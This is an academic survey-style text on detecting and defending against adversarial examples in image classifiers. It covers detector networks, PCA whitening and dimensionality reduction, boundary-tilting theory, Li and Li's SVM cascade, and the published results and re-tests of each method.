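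Metzen and colleagues used only ten classes, which probably made detection easier. *SafetyNet* (2017) describes a detector that applies a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, to a network's late layers. In those experiments, the DeepFool attack found undetected examples more easily when there were more classes. The paper suggests that, with many classes, an attack can exploit a small local error without producing unusual values inside the network. DeepFool became much weaker when it had to produce a label outside the network's five most likely ones for the original image. A set of 1,000 classes often includes one similar to the correct class, such as another breed of dog, but Metzen and colleagues had removed most of these similar classes.

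### Results with a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner re-tested Metzen and colleagues' detector in 2017 and confirmed that it catches about 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM and JSMA. Against their own attack, the best version they could train had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%, which is an accuracy of 76.5% on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial.

Carlini and Wagner also trained Gong and colleagues' detector on images from their own attack. On MNIST, it detected new adversarial images from that attack with 98% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it caught 70% of adversarial images but also flagged 40% of clean ones. Carlini and Wagner write that Gong and colleagues never claimed to protect CIFAR-10 classifiers, although they did report near-perfect results on that dataset with adversarial images made using FGSM.

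The size of the distortion probably accounts for much of the gap. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an FGSM change of 0.03 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.7. In the re-test, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average of 0.169 to fool the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Metzen and colleagues' L2 limits ran from about 0.08 to 0.31 on the same scale. Their detector was therefore tested on changes about as small as those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and its accuracy of roughly 80% on the harder settings is not far from the 76.5% in the re-test. The two studies' results look further apart than they are because one study reported accuracy and the other the false positive rate.

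Researchers disagree about how hard the detector is to train. Wiyatno and colleagues note that Metzen and colleagues claimed to need little tuning, while Carlini and Wagner found training very difficult and sensitive to the settings. The failure on ImageNet suggests that Carlini and Wagner are right, at least when the distortion is small.

### Why such small changes are detectable

A small network can, surprisingly, detect changes that a person cannot see. To explain this, Metzen and colleagues drew on *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016), which proposed an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

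Tanay and Griffin accept that many tiny changes can add up to a large change in a weighted sum, but they object that the sum also grows with the number of pixels, so the change doesn't get larger in proportion. To test this, they enlarged handwritten threes and sevens from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained linear classifiers on both sizes. The changes needed to fool the classifier were just as visible in the large images as in the small ones.

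In their own account, real images fill only a thin sheet, called a manifold, within the space of all possible images. The boundary between two labels has to cut through the sheet in the right place for the classifier to label clean images correctly, but its angle to the sheet hardly affects those labels. If the boundary tilts until it is almost parallel to the sheet, the classifier can still label clean images well, even though they all lie very close to the boundary.

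For example, suppose two classes of points lie on a plane, one around (−1, 0) and the other around (1, 0), and the points' heights typically differ from zero by only 0.001. A vertical boundary halfway between the classes separates them, and a point at (1, 0) must move a distance of 1 to reach it.

If the boundary is tilted by 81 degrees about its midpoint, it still separates the two classes almost perfectly, because all the points have nearly the same height. But the point at (1, 0) is now only 0.16 from the boundary, and the shortest move across takes it to about (0.98, −0.15). Its horizontal position has hardly changed, so it still looks like a member of its class, but its height is now about 150 times the usual variation. Clean data hardly vary in that direction, so a detector that checked the height would catch the change.

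Tanay and Griffin worked out how little the tilt affects clean data. Let the data follow a normal distribution with variance *v*₁ along the sheet and *v*₂ in the direction of the tilt. Tilting the boundary from angle θ₁ to θ₂ then changes the labels of this share of the data:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_2}{v_1}}\,\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_2}{v_1}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

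With variances of 1 and 0.000001, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels, which would barely affect ordinary test accuracy. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. A classifier can sometimes get a few more training images right by using directions in which the data hardly vary. In their experiments with linear classifiers, strong regularisation, which penalises this kind of overfitting during training, kept the tilt small.

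If this account is right, a detector only has to recognise images that have moved off the sheet towards a nearby boundary, rather than every image that has left it. Metzen and colleagues think the detector may learn the directions of these boundaries from the adversarial examples in its training data.

Detection also requires attacks to be regular. There may be many ways to push an image across a decision boundary, and a small detector could not learn to recognize attacks that used them haphazardly. Metzen and colleagues take their good results as evidence that the attacks they tested are consistent. They compare this with a finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that a single fixed pattern can fool a network on a large share of images. Such patterns show that some regularity exists, but there are many of them and they have little in common. Metzen and colleagues therefore suggest that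 attackers could become harder to detect by adding randomness to how they alter images.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, stress that when data lie on a low-dimensional sheet in a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off the sheet. An attacker can choose among these directions, and a detector that has learned only a few of them may miss adversarial examples in the others.

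The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Metzen and colleagues did not measure how far their adversarial images lay from the sheet, or check which features their detector used. Tanay and Griffin's formulas are for straight boundaries, but a deep network's boundaries are curved.

The theory also suggests a test on adversarially trained classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, so that adversarial changes move an image towards real images of the other class instead of off the sheet. If so, a detector of this kind should do worse at protecting these classifiers, because adversarial examples would no longer stand out in the same way. Combining adversarial training with a detector might then help less than expected.

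### Comparison with the outlier class

All three designs require the defender to attack the classifier first, but they differ in what the defender does next. The amount of computation the attack takes depends on the method. For 45,000 training images, FGSM needs 45,000 gradient computations, while the basic iterative method with ten steps needs 450,000.

| | Outlier class | Network on the image | Network on a hidden layer |
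|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender trains | The whole classifier again | A second full network | A small add-on network |
| Extra computation per input | Almost none | A second network | A small network |
| Access to hidden layers in use | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Labels for clean inputs | May change | Stay the same | Stay the same |

Gong and colleagues' detector is the easiest to add to an existing system. They describe it as a preprocessing step that makes no assumptions about the classifier, so an operator can install it without modifying anything else. The operator still needs adversarial examples to train it, and generating them usually requires access to the classifier's gradients or to a similar network. Metzen and colleagues' detector takes less computation to run because it reuses features the classifier has already computed, but it only works if the operator can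 read the classifier's hidden layers.

Both separate detectors leave the classifier's labels unchanged, whereas adding an outlier class slightly lowers accuracy on clean data. Grosse and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 percentage points on the Android apps to 2 on the medical samples. But this comparison favors the separate detectors, because a clean image flagged by an outlier class counts as a classification error and one flagged by a separate detector does not, even though the user gets no answer in either case.

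A fairer measure is the share of clean images that the whole system both accepts and labels correctly. If the CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.3% accuracy is paired with a detector that has a 10% false positive rate, and the false positives are spread evenly across clean images, the system accepts and correctly labels about 82% of them. With the 28% false positive rate that Carlini and Wagner measured, the share falls to about 66%. By this measure, a separate detector can reduce performance far more than an outlier class does, even though the detector never changes a label.

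A separate detector is easier to update than an outlier class. When a new attack appears, the operator can retrain the detector alone, and the classifier's labels stay the same. With an outlier class, every update produces a new classifier, which the operator has to retest on clean data before using. The advantage disappears when the classifier itself changes. Its feature maps are then different, so a detector that reads them needs retraining, and the old adversarial examples may no longer fool the new classifier.

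## Using the principal components of the image

Unlike the outlier class and the detector networks, principal component analysis (PCA) needs only clean images. It separates the directions in which clean images vary a lot from those in which they hardly vary. Some defences detect adversarial examples by checking whether an input is unusual in the directions where clean images hardly vary. Others use a classifier that ignores those directions, which limits what an attacker can do but doesn't detect adversarial examples.

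### Principal components and whitening

A greyscale image with 784 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pixel's value. A collection of images forms a cloud of points. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud has the largest variance. The second is the perpendicular direction with the largest remaining variance, and so on until there are as many components as pixels. An image's position along a component is its coefficient on that component. The 784 coefficients together contain the same information as the 784 pixels.

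Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the first principal components of a set of photographs are broad patterns of light and dark, and the last are fine patterns in which neighbouring pixels differ. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (Yadav, Mundra and colleagues, 2020) shows that most of the variance in CIFAR-10 lies along the first few of the 3,072 components.

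To find the components, one subtracts the average training image from every image, computes the covariance matrix *C* of the results, and factorises it:

$$C = U\Sigma U^{\mathsf T}$$

The columns of *U* are the components, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains their variances, from largest to smallest. The coefficients of a centred image *x* are *U*ᵀ*x*. Whitening then divides each coefficient by its standard deviation, the square root of its variance:

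$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,U^{\mathsf T}x$$

After whitening, every coefficient has a variance of 1 across the training images, so a value of 3 is about as unusual on the first component as on the last.

For example, suppose images have only two coefficients, with variances of 100 and 0.01, so their standard deviations are 10 and 0.1. If an attacker changes the first coefficient by 0.5, its whitened value moves by only 0.05, which is hard to detect because clean images ordinarily vary by much more. Changing the second coefficient by 0.5 causes the same distortion but moves its whitened value by 5. This is easy to detect because, if clean coefficients follow a normal distribution, fewer than one clean image in a million has a value that far from the average.

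This fits Tanay and Griffin's account, in which adversarial examples lie off the thin sheet that contains the real images. PCA gives a flat approximation of that sheet, with the first components running along it and the last ones pointing away from it.

### Scoring an image by its last components

Hendrycks and Gimpel whiten the input and keep only its last coefficients. The detector's score is the variance of these coefficients within the image, and a high score suggests the image is adversarial. On MNIST, the score uses 85 coefficients, from the 700th to the 784th. On CIFAR-10, it uses 573, starting at the 2,500th. They also tested the detector on Tiny-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, where the score starts at the 10,000th of 12,288 coefficients.

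Combining many coefficients can reveal changes that look normal in each one. Suppose an attack moves each of the 573 coefficients on CIFAR-10 up or down by one standard deviation. No single coefficient would look strange, but their variance would rise from about 1 to about 2. If clean coefficients were independent and normally distributed, the variance of 573 of them would typically differ from 1 by only about 0.06. This variance differs more between real photographs, partly because some are grainier than others, so the attack would stand out less than these figures suggest.

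Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, worked out how much an attack can raise the variance on a single component. Let λ be the component's variance across clean images and *d* the L2 length of the change. If the change is independent of the image, which is only roughly true of real attacks, then

$$\frac{\text{variance across attacked images}}{\text{variance across clean images}}\;\le\;1+\frac{d^2}{\lambda}$$

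If two components have variances of 100 and 0.01 and a change has length 0.5, the limit is 1.0025 on the first component and 26 on the second. A change cannot reach the limit on every component, because it has to divide its length among them. When Cheng and colleagues measured changes to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FGSM came much closer to the limit on the last component than random noise did. So adversarial changes seem to fall more heavily on the last component than random changes do.

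Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their detector on FGSM with a step of 10 on the 0–255 scale and on an iterative attack with steps of 1. They kept only images that the classifier assigned the chosen wrong label with a probability above 50%. The table shows the AUROC.

| Dataset | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 100% | 100% |

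These are very good results for a detector that uses only one number and was built without adversarial examples, but not all of them hold against stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference on MNIST with their own attack, but traced it to the blank borders around the digits. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their detector. Let *v* be the score of the altered image, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the scores of clean images. They added two terms to the loss that the iterative attack minimises:

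$$-\log(\mu+\sigma-v)\;-\;\log(v-\mu+\sigma)$$

Both terms are small when *v* is close to μ, and one of them grows without limit as *v* approaches μ + σ or μ − σ. This should keep the score within one standard deviation of the clean average. With these terms, the attack produced no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of CIFAR-10 images. The terms were not tried on Tiny-ImageNet, where the attack used someone else's code.

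This test was harder for the attacker than real use would be. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, a detector that flags every score more than one standard deviation from the average would flag about a third of clean images. A usable detector would have to accept a wider range of scores, and an attacker's images could score anywhere in that range without being flagged.

The search method may also be to blame. The logarithms are defined only inside the permitted range, so the attack cannot recover once a step takes it outside. On MNIST that range is so narrow that even a small step could leave it. Every FGSM image there scored more than ten billion standard deviations above the clean average. A better attack leaves the last components unchanged, which keeps the score the same.

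Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that future attacks might bypass the detector completely. They recommended combining several detectors, so that evading all of them would require a more visible change to the image. Their evidence for this came from a second detector, which checks whether the classifier's output probabilities are spread out in the usual way. They evaded it on CIFAR-10 in 63% to 83% of attempts, depending on how closely the probabilities had to match those of clean images, but the average L2 distortion rose from 0.43 to between 1.08 and 2.82.

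### Training the classifier on the first components

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, used PCA differently. Their classifier receives only the first *K* coefficients of each input. (Some later papers cite this work under its original title, which began "Dimensionality Reduction as a Defense".) The procedure is short:

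1. Compute the principal components of the clean training data.
2. Replace each training input with its first *K* coefficients.
3. Train a new classifier on these coefficients.
4. In use, convert every input in the same way before classifying it.

This system tries to label adversarial examples correctly and never flags or rejects an input, but it uses the same idea as Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector. Changes along the discarded components have no effect on the output, so if successful attacks depend on those components, the attacker will need a much larger distortion.

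The first layer of most classifiers already computes weighted sums of the pixels, so a classifier could learn to discard the last principal components by itself. Bhagoji and colleagues argue that removing them explicitly could still make a difference, because ordinary training doesn't encourage this. It rewards accuracy on clean data, not resistance to attack.

They show this in detail for a linear support vector machine (SVM). For two classes, an SVM computes a score *w*·*x* + *b* and chooses the class by its sign. Training minimises

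$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+\sum_i \max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

where *y* is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The sum penalises training inputs that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term is the regularisation, which makes large weights expensive.

Now suppose the defender multiplies every input by an invertible matrix *B* before training. The SVM learns weights *u* for the transformed inputs, which is equivalent to using weights *w* = *B*ᵀ*u* on the original ones. Written in terms of *w*, the sum stays the same, but the regularisation becomes

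$$\tfrac12\,w^{\mathsf T}(B^{\mathsf T}B)^{-1}w$$

If *B* halves the size of one component, the penalty on any weight on that component quadruples. The penalty grows without limit as the defender shrinks the component further, and removing the component altogether rules out any weight on it. A transformation can therefore raise the penalty for selected directions, whereas ordinary regularisation can only raise it for all weights together.

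The last components should be penalized because an SVM needs large weights to use them. For the two earlier coefficients, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, to influence the score equally, the second needs a weight 100 times as large as the first, such as 100 for the second and 1 for the first. An image one standard deviation above the average on both then gets 10 from each, for a total score of 20. An attacker can bring this score to zero by lowering the second coefficient by 0.2. If the SVM uses only the first coefficient, it loses half of its evidence and the score drops to 10, but the attacker has to lower that coefficient by 10, a change 50 times as large.

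Bhagoji and colleagues found this pattern in an SVM trained on MNIST. Many components with very little variance had large weights, and the weights tended to shrink as the variance grew. The first component was an exception. It had the largest weight because it runs close to the line between the class averages. When they trained the SVM on only the first components, the pattern mostly disappeared.

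### Results for reduced-dimension classifiers

The following results are for attackers who knew all the details of the defended classifier. Besides MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues used a dataset of phone sensor readings from 30 people, from which the classifier has to recognise six activities, such as sitting and walking upstairs. The neural network had two fully connected hidden layers of 100 units, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack on the neural network and an exact method for linear classifiers on the SVMs. The arrows run from the ordinary classifier to the one that uses fewer principal components.

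| Data and classifier | Components kept | Accuracy on clean data | L2 distortion needed | Attack success at that distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVM | 80 of 784 | 91.5% → 90.6% | 0.16 → 0.95 | 50% |
| MNIST, neural network | 40 of 784 | 97.5% → 96.7% | 1.5 → 2.16 | 90% |
| Phone sensors, SVM | 70 of 561 | 96.7% → 94.4% | 0.65 → 0.93 | 90% |

The defense increased the distortion the attacker needed about sixfold for the SVM on MNIST, but only about 1.4 times for the neural network and the phone data. Some of the paper's claims are more favorable than its figures support. It calls the increase on the phone data twofold, and its summary gives the accuracy loss of the SVM on MNIST as 0.22%, although its accuracy figures differ by 0.88 percentage points.

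The defence looks much stronger if the attacker doesn't know about it. At an L2 distortion of 0.5, the attack on the ordinary MNIST SVM succeeded 99% of the time. When Bhagoji and colleagues passed the same altered images to the SVM with 80 components, 2% still succeeded. Attacks designed for that SVM succeeded 20% of the time, because an informed attacker can concentrate the distortion on the components that the defence keeps, while an unaware attacker puts much of it into components that the defence discards.

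Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a softer method, which they call anti-whitening. It multiplies each coefficient by a power of its standard deviation, whereas whitening divides by the standard deviation. The classifier can still use the last components, but it needs larger weights to do so. On the neural network, this worked slightly better than removing components. Under a one-step attack with an L2 distortion of 1.5, the attack's success rate fell from 72% to 34%, compared with 39% for the network with 40 components. Accuracy on clean digits fell by 0.15 points instead of 0.76.

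They acknowledged that the defence helped only marginally on a convolutional network, which had an accuracy of 98.9% on clean digits. They suggested that PCA removes local information that convolutional layers rely on. The best image classifiers at the time were convolutional, so this weakness greatly limited the method's usefulness for images.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner trained 26 fully connected networks on MNIST, each using a different number of principal components between 9 and 784, and ran a fully informed attack on all of them. The network with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring nearly three times as much distortion as the network with all 784. Networks with more than 25 components classified at least 97% of clean digits correctly, and those with fewer were less accurate.

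This gain is larger than the 1.4 times that Bhagoji and colleagues found with the same attack, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Carlini and Wagner kept fewer components, aimed for particular wrong labels and averaged the distortion over all images.

However, almost any ordinary convolutional network required more distortion to fool than the network with 25 components, and such a network classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. A convolutional network without PCA would therefore have been both more robust and more accurate.

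One could object that this only shows how fragile fully connected networks are, and that a convolutional network might benefit from PCA too. The difficulty is that a list of 25 coefficients has no spatial layout for convolutional layers to work on. Bhagoji and colleagues had described a way around this in an earlier version, and Carlini and Wagner tested it. The system computes the first *K* coefficients and immediately converts them back into an image:

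$$\hat{x}=U_K U_K^{\mathsf T}x$$

Here *U*ₖ contains the first *K* components. The result has 784 pixels again, but it can vary in only *K* directions. A convolutional network trained on these images reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components. It was no harder to fool than one trained on the original images.

Any such defence may be limited in how much information it can remove. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) note in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* that a classifier has to retain information about many classes. They apply PCA much more aggressively inside novelty detectors, which only have to recognise a single class and flag everything else.

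### Whether attacks need the last components

The two defences rely on different claims about the last principal components. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector requires that adversarial changes usually show up in those components, while Bhagoji and colleagues' defence requires that attackers need them to fool the classifier with a small change. The first claim can be true without the second. Attacks might usually alter the last components because that is the easiest way to fool the classifier, but an attacker who knows that a detector checks them might still succeed with a small change to other components.

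Carlini and Wagner's convolutional networks are evidence against the claim that small attacks need the last principal components. If the claim were true, removing the last 759 of the 784 components should have made small attacks much harder, but it made no difference. However, Carlini and Wagner trained these networks on the simplified images, so the networks might have become vulnerable along the first components because they had no others to use. An ordinary network might still be vulnerable mainly through the last components.

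In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, of which it classified 92.1% correctly. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that could change an image only along chosen principal components, computed separately for each class. The limit on L2 distortion was the same for every choice of components.

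| Components the attack could use | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| First 500 | 12% |
| Last 500 | 22% |
| All 3,072 | 5.3% |

The attack worked when restricted to either the first 500 or the last 500 components, but it worked better with the first 500. An attacker can therefore fool the network most of the time without changing the last components. The unrestricted attack worked best, which may explain why adversarial images often have unusual last coefficients, since an attacker with no reason to avoid the last components will change them when that helps.

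Xiao and colleagues treat the first components as an approximation of the sheet on which real images lie, and conclude that many adversarial examples stay on the sheet. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because the real sheet is probably curved and has far fewer than 500 dimensions, so an image can leave it while moving only along the first 500 components. A PCA-based detector cannot detect this, because it measures only how far an image has moved along the last components.

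If an attacker changes only the first principal components, the last coefficients stay the same as in the clean image, so Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector gives both images the same score. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial digits this way, and the detector did not flag them.

### Sparse components

More recent work on reduced-dimension classifiers has replaced ordinary principal components with sparse ones. An ordinary component usually involves nearly every pixel, whereas sparse PCA uses high-variance directions that each involve only a few. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compared the two on MNIST and on a two-class CIFAR-10 task. With a small neural network after the projection, accuracy fell more slowly under strong attacks when the components were sparse, and accuracy on clean images remained competitive.

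They also proved how much distortion a linear classifier can withstand after such a projection. Let *W* be the matrix that computes the coefficients, *u* the classifier's weights, and *m* the size of the score for a correctly classified image. No attack can change the label if the largest change to any pixel is below

$$\frac{m}{\|W^{\mathsf T}u\|_1}$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute weights that the whole system gives to the pixels. This reverses the calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε can change the score by at most ε times that sum. For L2 distortion, the denominator is the Euclidean length of the vector of those weights.

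Sparsity helps with the first limit. A component of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels has a weight of 1/28 on each pixel, and the weights add up to 28. If the component involves only 16 pixels, each weight is 1/4 and the sum is 4. An attacker who can shift every pixel by 0.1 can move the first component's coefficient by 2.8 but the second's by only 0.4.

Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity also improves the L2 limit, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. Both components in the example have length 1, so an L2 change of a given size can move either coefficient equally far. Sparse components also may not be perpendicular, in which case one change can move several coefficients strongly at once. Their better results against L2 attacks must have some other cause, such as a larger score *m* or a difference in what the network learned.

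The main comparison was between sparse and ordinary principal components. Ordinary components did worse than a plain convolutional network in the 2017 re-test, so improving on them doesn't yet make PCA a good defence for image classifiers.

### Later detectors based on PCA

Among later PCA-based detectors, Cheng and colleagues' stays closest to the original idea. It measures how unusual an image's last 32 coefficients are compared with those of clean images. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 88.5%. Using the first 32 coefficients instead gave an AUROC of 50%, the same as guessing. Adding measurements of how sharply the classifier's loss curves around the image raised the detector's AUROC to 94.9%.

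The combined detector's AUROC was at least 99.9% for attacks that could change every colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, but 84.6% for DeepFool. A change of 8 to every value is roughly ten times as large, in L2 length, as the change the Carlini–Wagner attack needed in the 2017 re-test. These detectors have therefore done best on changes much larger than an attacker needs.

Yadav and colleagues' detector adds random noise to the last 1,000 principal component coefficients of a CIFAR-10 image, converts the result back to pixels, and checks whether the classifier still gives the same label. It repeats this up to 25 times and flags the image if the label ever changes. They reason that clean images usually lie well inside the region for their label, while many attacks stop just after crossing the boundary.

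With 25 repetitions, the detector flagged every image from the Carlini–Wagner attack and 95% of those from L-BFGS, but only 75% of those from FGSM and PGD. The false positive rate was 1.9%. FGSM was the easiest attack to detect with Hendrycks and Gimpel's method, but it is one of the hardest to detect here. FGSM and PGD don't search for the smallest successful change, so their images can end up well past the decision boundary, where a little noise no longer changes the label. The Carlini–Wagner attack can also produce such images with a higher κ, which would probably make them harder to detect.

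The classifier also has to process each noisy copy, which takes time. An adaptive version stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough that the image is adversarial or that it isn't. When half of the images were adversarial, it needed about two copies per image on average instead of 13 to 16.

For larger photographs, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, apply PCA to each image separately, treating the 224 rows of an ImageNet photograph as 224 data points. This step therefore needs no other images. They then rebuild the photograph from fewer and fewer components until the classifier's prediction changes. The detector uses the number of components left at that point and the classifier's confidence.

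Adversarial and clean photographs tend to have different pairs of numbers, and a small classifier can learn to tell them apart. Its accuracy averaged 93.4% when it was trained on one combination of attack and network and tested on others. Jere and colleagues used only 100 adversarial images for each of nine combinations, and none of the attacks tried to evade the detector. The method needs images with many rows, so it wouldn't work on MNIST or CIFAR-10. It may also have to run the image classifier more than a hundred times for a single input.

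The most recent of these detectors applies PCA to similarity scores instead of pixels. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, use CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to score the input against ten phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They then combine the ten scores into one number, using a single direction found by PCA on the scores of 200 clean images.

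The detector uses the first principal component of the ten scores, the direction in which they vary most, rather than the last. This is a convenient summary because the scores already measure signs of tampering. The detector needs no access to the classifier. In tests with seven attacks, it had the best average result of the methods compared on three of four classifiers and the second best on the other. Images altered by DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack were the hardest to distinguish from clean ones.

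The wording of the phrases matters a great deal. Krakover and colleagues describe a phrase that means nearly the same as two of the ten but separates clean and adversarial images poorly. A defender probably has to try phrases on some adversarial examples to find out which ones work, even though the PCA step uses only clean images.

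## A cascade of linear classifiers on the hidden layers

In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) built a detector from linear support vector machines (SVMs), which are much simpler than a neural network. Like Metzen and colleagues' subnetwork, the detector uses the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers, which it measures partly with PCA. The SVMs form a chain, one for each layer, and each can classify an image as clean or pass it to the next. Training them requires both clean images and adversarial examples.

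### A 99% detector that Li and Li abandoned

Li and Li began by running PCA on the outputs of a hidden layer instead of on pixels. They used the 4,096 outputs of the first fully connected layer in a VGG network, and fed the network the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 4,000 adversarial images made with L-BFGS.

On the first two components, the adversarial images were mixed in with the clean ones, though they lay mostly near the centre. On the last components, some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the average. Clean images almost never lie that far out, because they roughly follow a normal distribution there. Adversarial images generally varied less than clean ones along the first 500 to 700 components and more along the last 1,000 to 1,500.

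The weaker response also appeared in the logits. A clean image had about one label with a logit above 20, but only one adversarial image in a hundred had any. Yet the network was more than 90% confident in its wrong labels. This is possible because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and the attack had lowered the logits of the competing labels even more than that of the winning one. Suppose there are 1,000 labels. If a clean image has a logit of 22 for the top label and 14 for every other, the top label's probability is 75%. If an adversarial image has a logit of 12 for the top label and 2 for every other, the probability is 96%.

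A classifier that used the last components separated adversarial from clean images with over 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned it because those components contribute almost nothing to the network's decision, so an attacker who knows about the detector can erase the traces of the attack from them and still get the wrong label. Li and Li didn't report an experiment confirming this, but Carlini and Wagner later evaded Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector in a similar way, by leaving the last components of the pixels unchanged.

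### Treating one image as a distribution

The differences along the first components were differences in spread, which a single image can't show because it is only one point. Li and Li solved this by using the convolutional layers, where a single image supplies many points. A layer with *K* filters outputs *K* feature maps, so each position in the maps has a list of *K* numbers. Li and Li treated each list as one draw from a *K*-dimensional distribution. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters and 224 by 224 positions, so one photograph yields 50,176 draws of 64 numbers each.

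The detector summarises these draws. For each filter it records the smallest and largest values and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. It also computes the principal components of the *K* numbers from clean training images and measures how far the new image's draws spread along each one:

$$s_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\frac{\big|u_j^{\mathsf T}(z_p-\bar z)\big|}{\sigma_j}$$

Here *z*ₚ is the list of numbers at position *p*, *z̄* is the average of these lists over clean images, *u*ⱼ is the *j*th component, σⱼ is the standard deviation of clean coefficients along that component, and *n* is the number of positions. If clean coefficients follow a normal distribution, *s*ⱼ is about 0.8 for a typical clean image. An attack that doubled the spread along component *j* would raise *s*ⱼ to about 1.6.

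Each layer yields 6*K* features, or 384 for the first layer of VGG-16. The extreme values were informative. In the first layer of AlexNet, they were smaller for adversarial images made with L-BFGS than for clean images, and Li and Li suggest that the attack works partly by damping the strong signals of the original picture.

### How the cascade works

The cascade comes from a face detector by Viola and Jones. Most parts of a photograph obviously contain no face, so a quick first test can discard them and leave the doubtful ones to later tests. Li and Li thought that clean images were the easy cases in detecting adversarial examples. In early experiments with VGG, the first convolutional layer was enough to identify more than 80% of clean images as clean without letting any adversarial ones through.

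They train the cascade as follows:

1. Draw from the pool of clean images as many as there are adversarial images.
2. Train a linear SVM to separate the two sets, using the features of the first convolutional layer.
3. Run this SVM on the whole pool and remove the clean images that it confidently recognises as clean.
4. Repeat with the next layer, adding its features to the earlier ones, until the layers or the clean images run out.

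Every SVM after the first therefore trains on the clean images that the earlier SVMs did not classify as clean. In use, an image leaves the cascade as soon as one stage classifies it as clean, and the system flags it as adversarial only if no stage does.

A stage that clears an adversarial image makes a mistake that no later stage can correct. Li and Li therefore set each threshold so that a stage passes on nearly all adversarial images, 97% on AlexNet and 98% on VGG. If *t*ᵢ and *f*ᵢ are the true and false positive rates of stage *i* on the inputs that reach it, the rates for the whole cascade are products:

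$$T=\prod_i t_i \qquad F=\prod_i f_i$$

Suppose a cascade has three stages, each with a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 30%, and receives 1,000 adversarial images and 1,000 clean ones.

| | Adversarial images remaining | Clean images remaining |
|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 980 | 300 |
| After stage 2 | 960 | 90 |
| After stage 3 | 941 | 27 |

Three mediocre classifiers together flag 94% of adversarial images and only 2.7% of clean ones. The low false positive rate depends on the rule for combining them. If any single stage could flag an image, and the stages erred independently, the rate would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

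The example is optimistic about the later stages. The clean images that reach them are the hard ones, so a real third stage may clear far fewer than 70% of them. Each extra stage also loses some adversarial images. Five stages that each keep 97% of the adversarial images they receive keep 86% overall, and nine stages that each keep 98% keep 83%. Li and Li used five layers of AlexNet and nine of VGG-16, so their cascades could not catch many more than that at the chosen thresholds.

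### Results on ImageNet

For the main experiments, Li and Li trained on 2,000 L-BFGS images and 45,000 clean ones, and tested on 2,000 other L-BFGS images and 5,000 other clean ones.

| Network | Images to detect | Detector | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | L-BFGS | One layer | 57.5% to 79.0% | – |
| AlexNet | L-BFGS | Cascade | 83.4% | 90.7% |
| VGG-16 | L-BFGS | One layer | 71.2% to 84.1% | – |
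| VGG-16 | L-BFGS | Cascade | 90.7% | – |
| AlexNet | Evolved images | Cascade | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50 | DeepFool | Cascade, three layers | – | Over 90% |

The cascade beat the best single layer by about 4 points on AlexNet and 7 on VGG-16. Li and Li think VGG-16 did better because it has more layers, each of which further constrains the attack. On AlexNet, the cascade also beat OpenMax, a method that looks only at the classifier's final outputs, by more than 9 points of AUROC.

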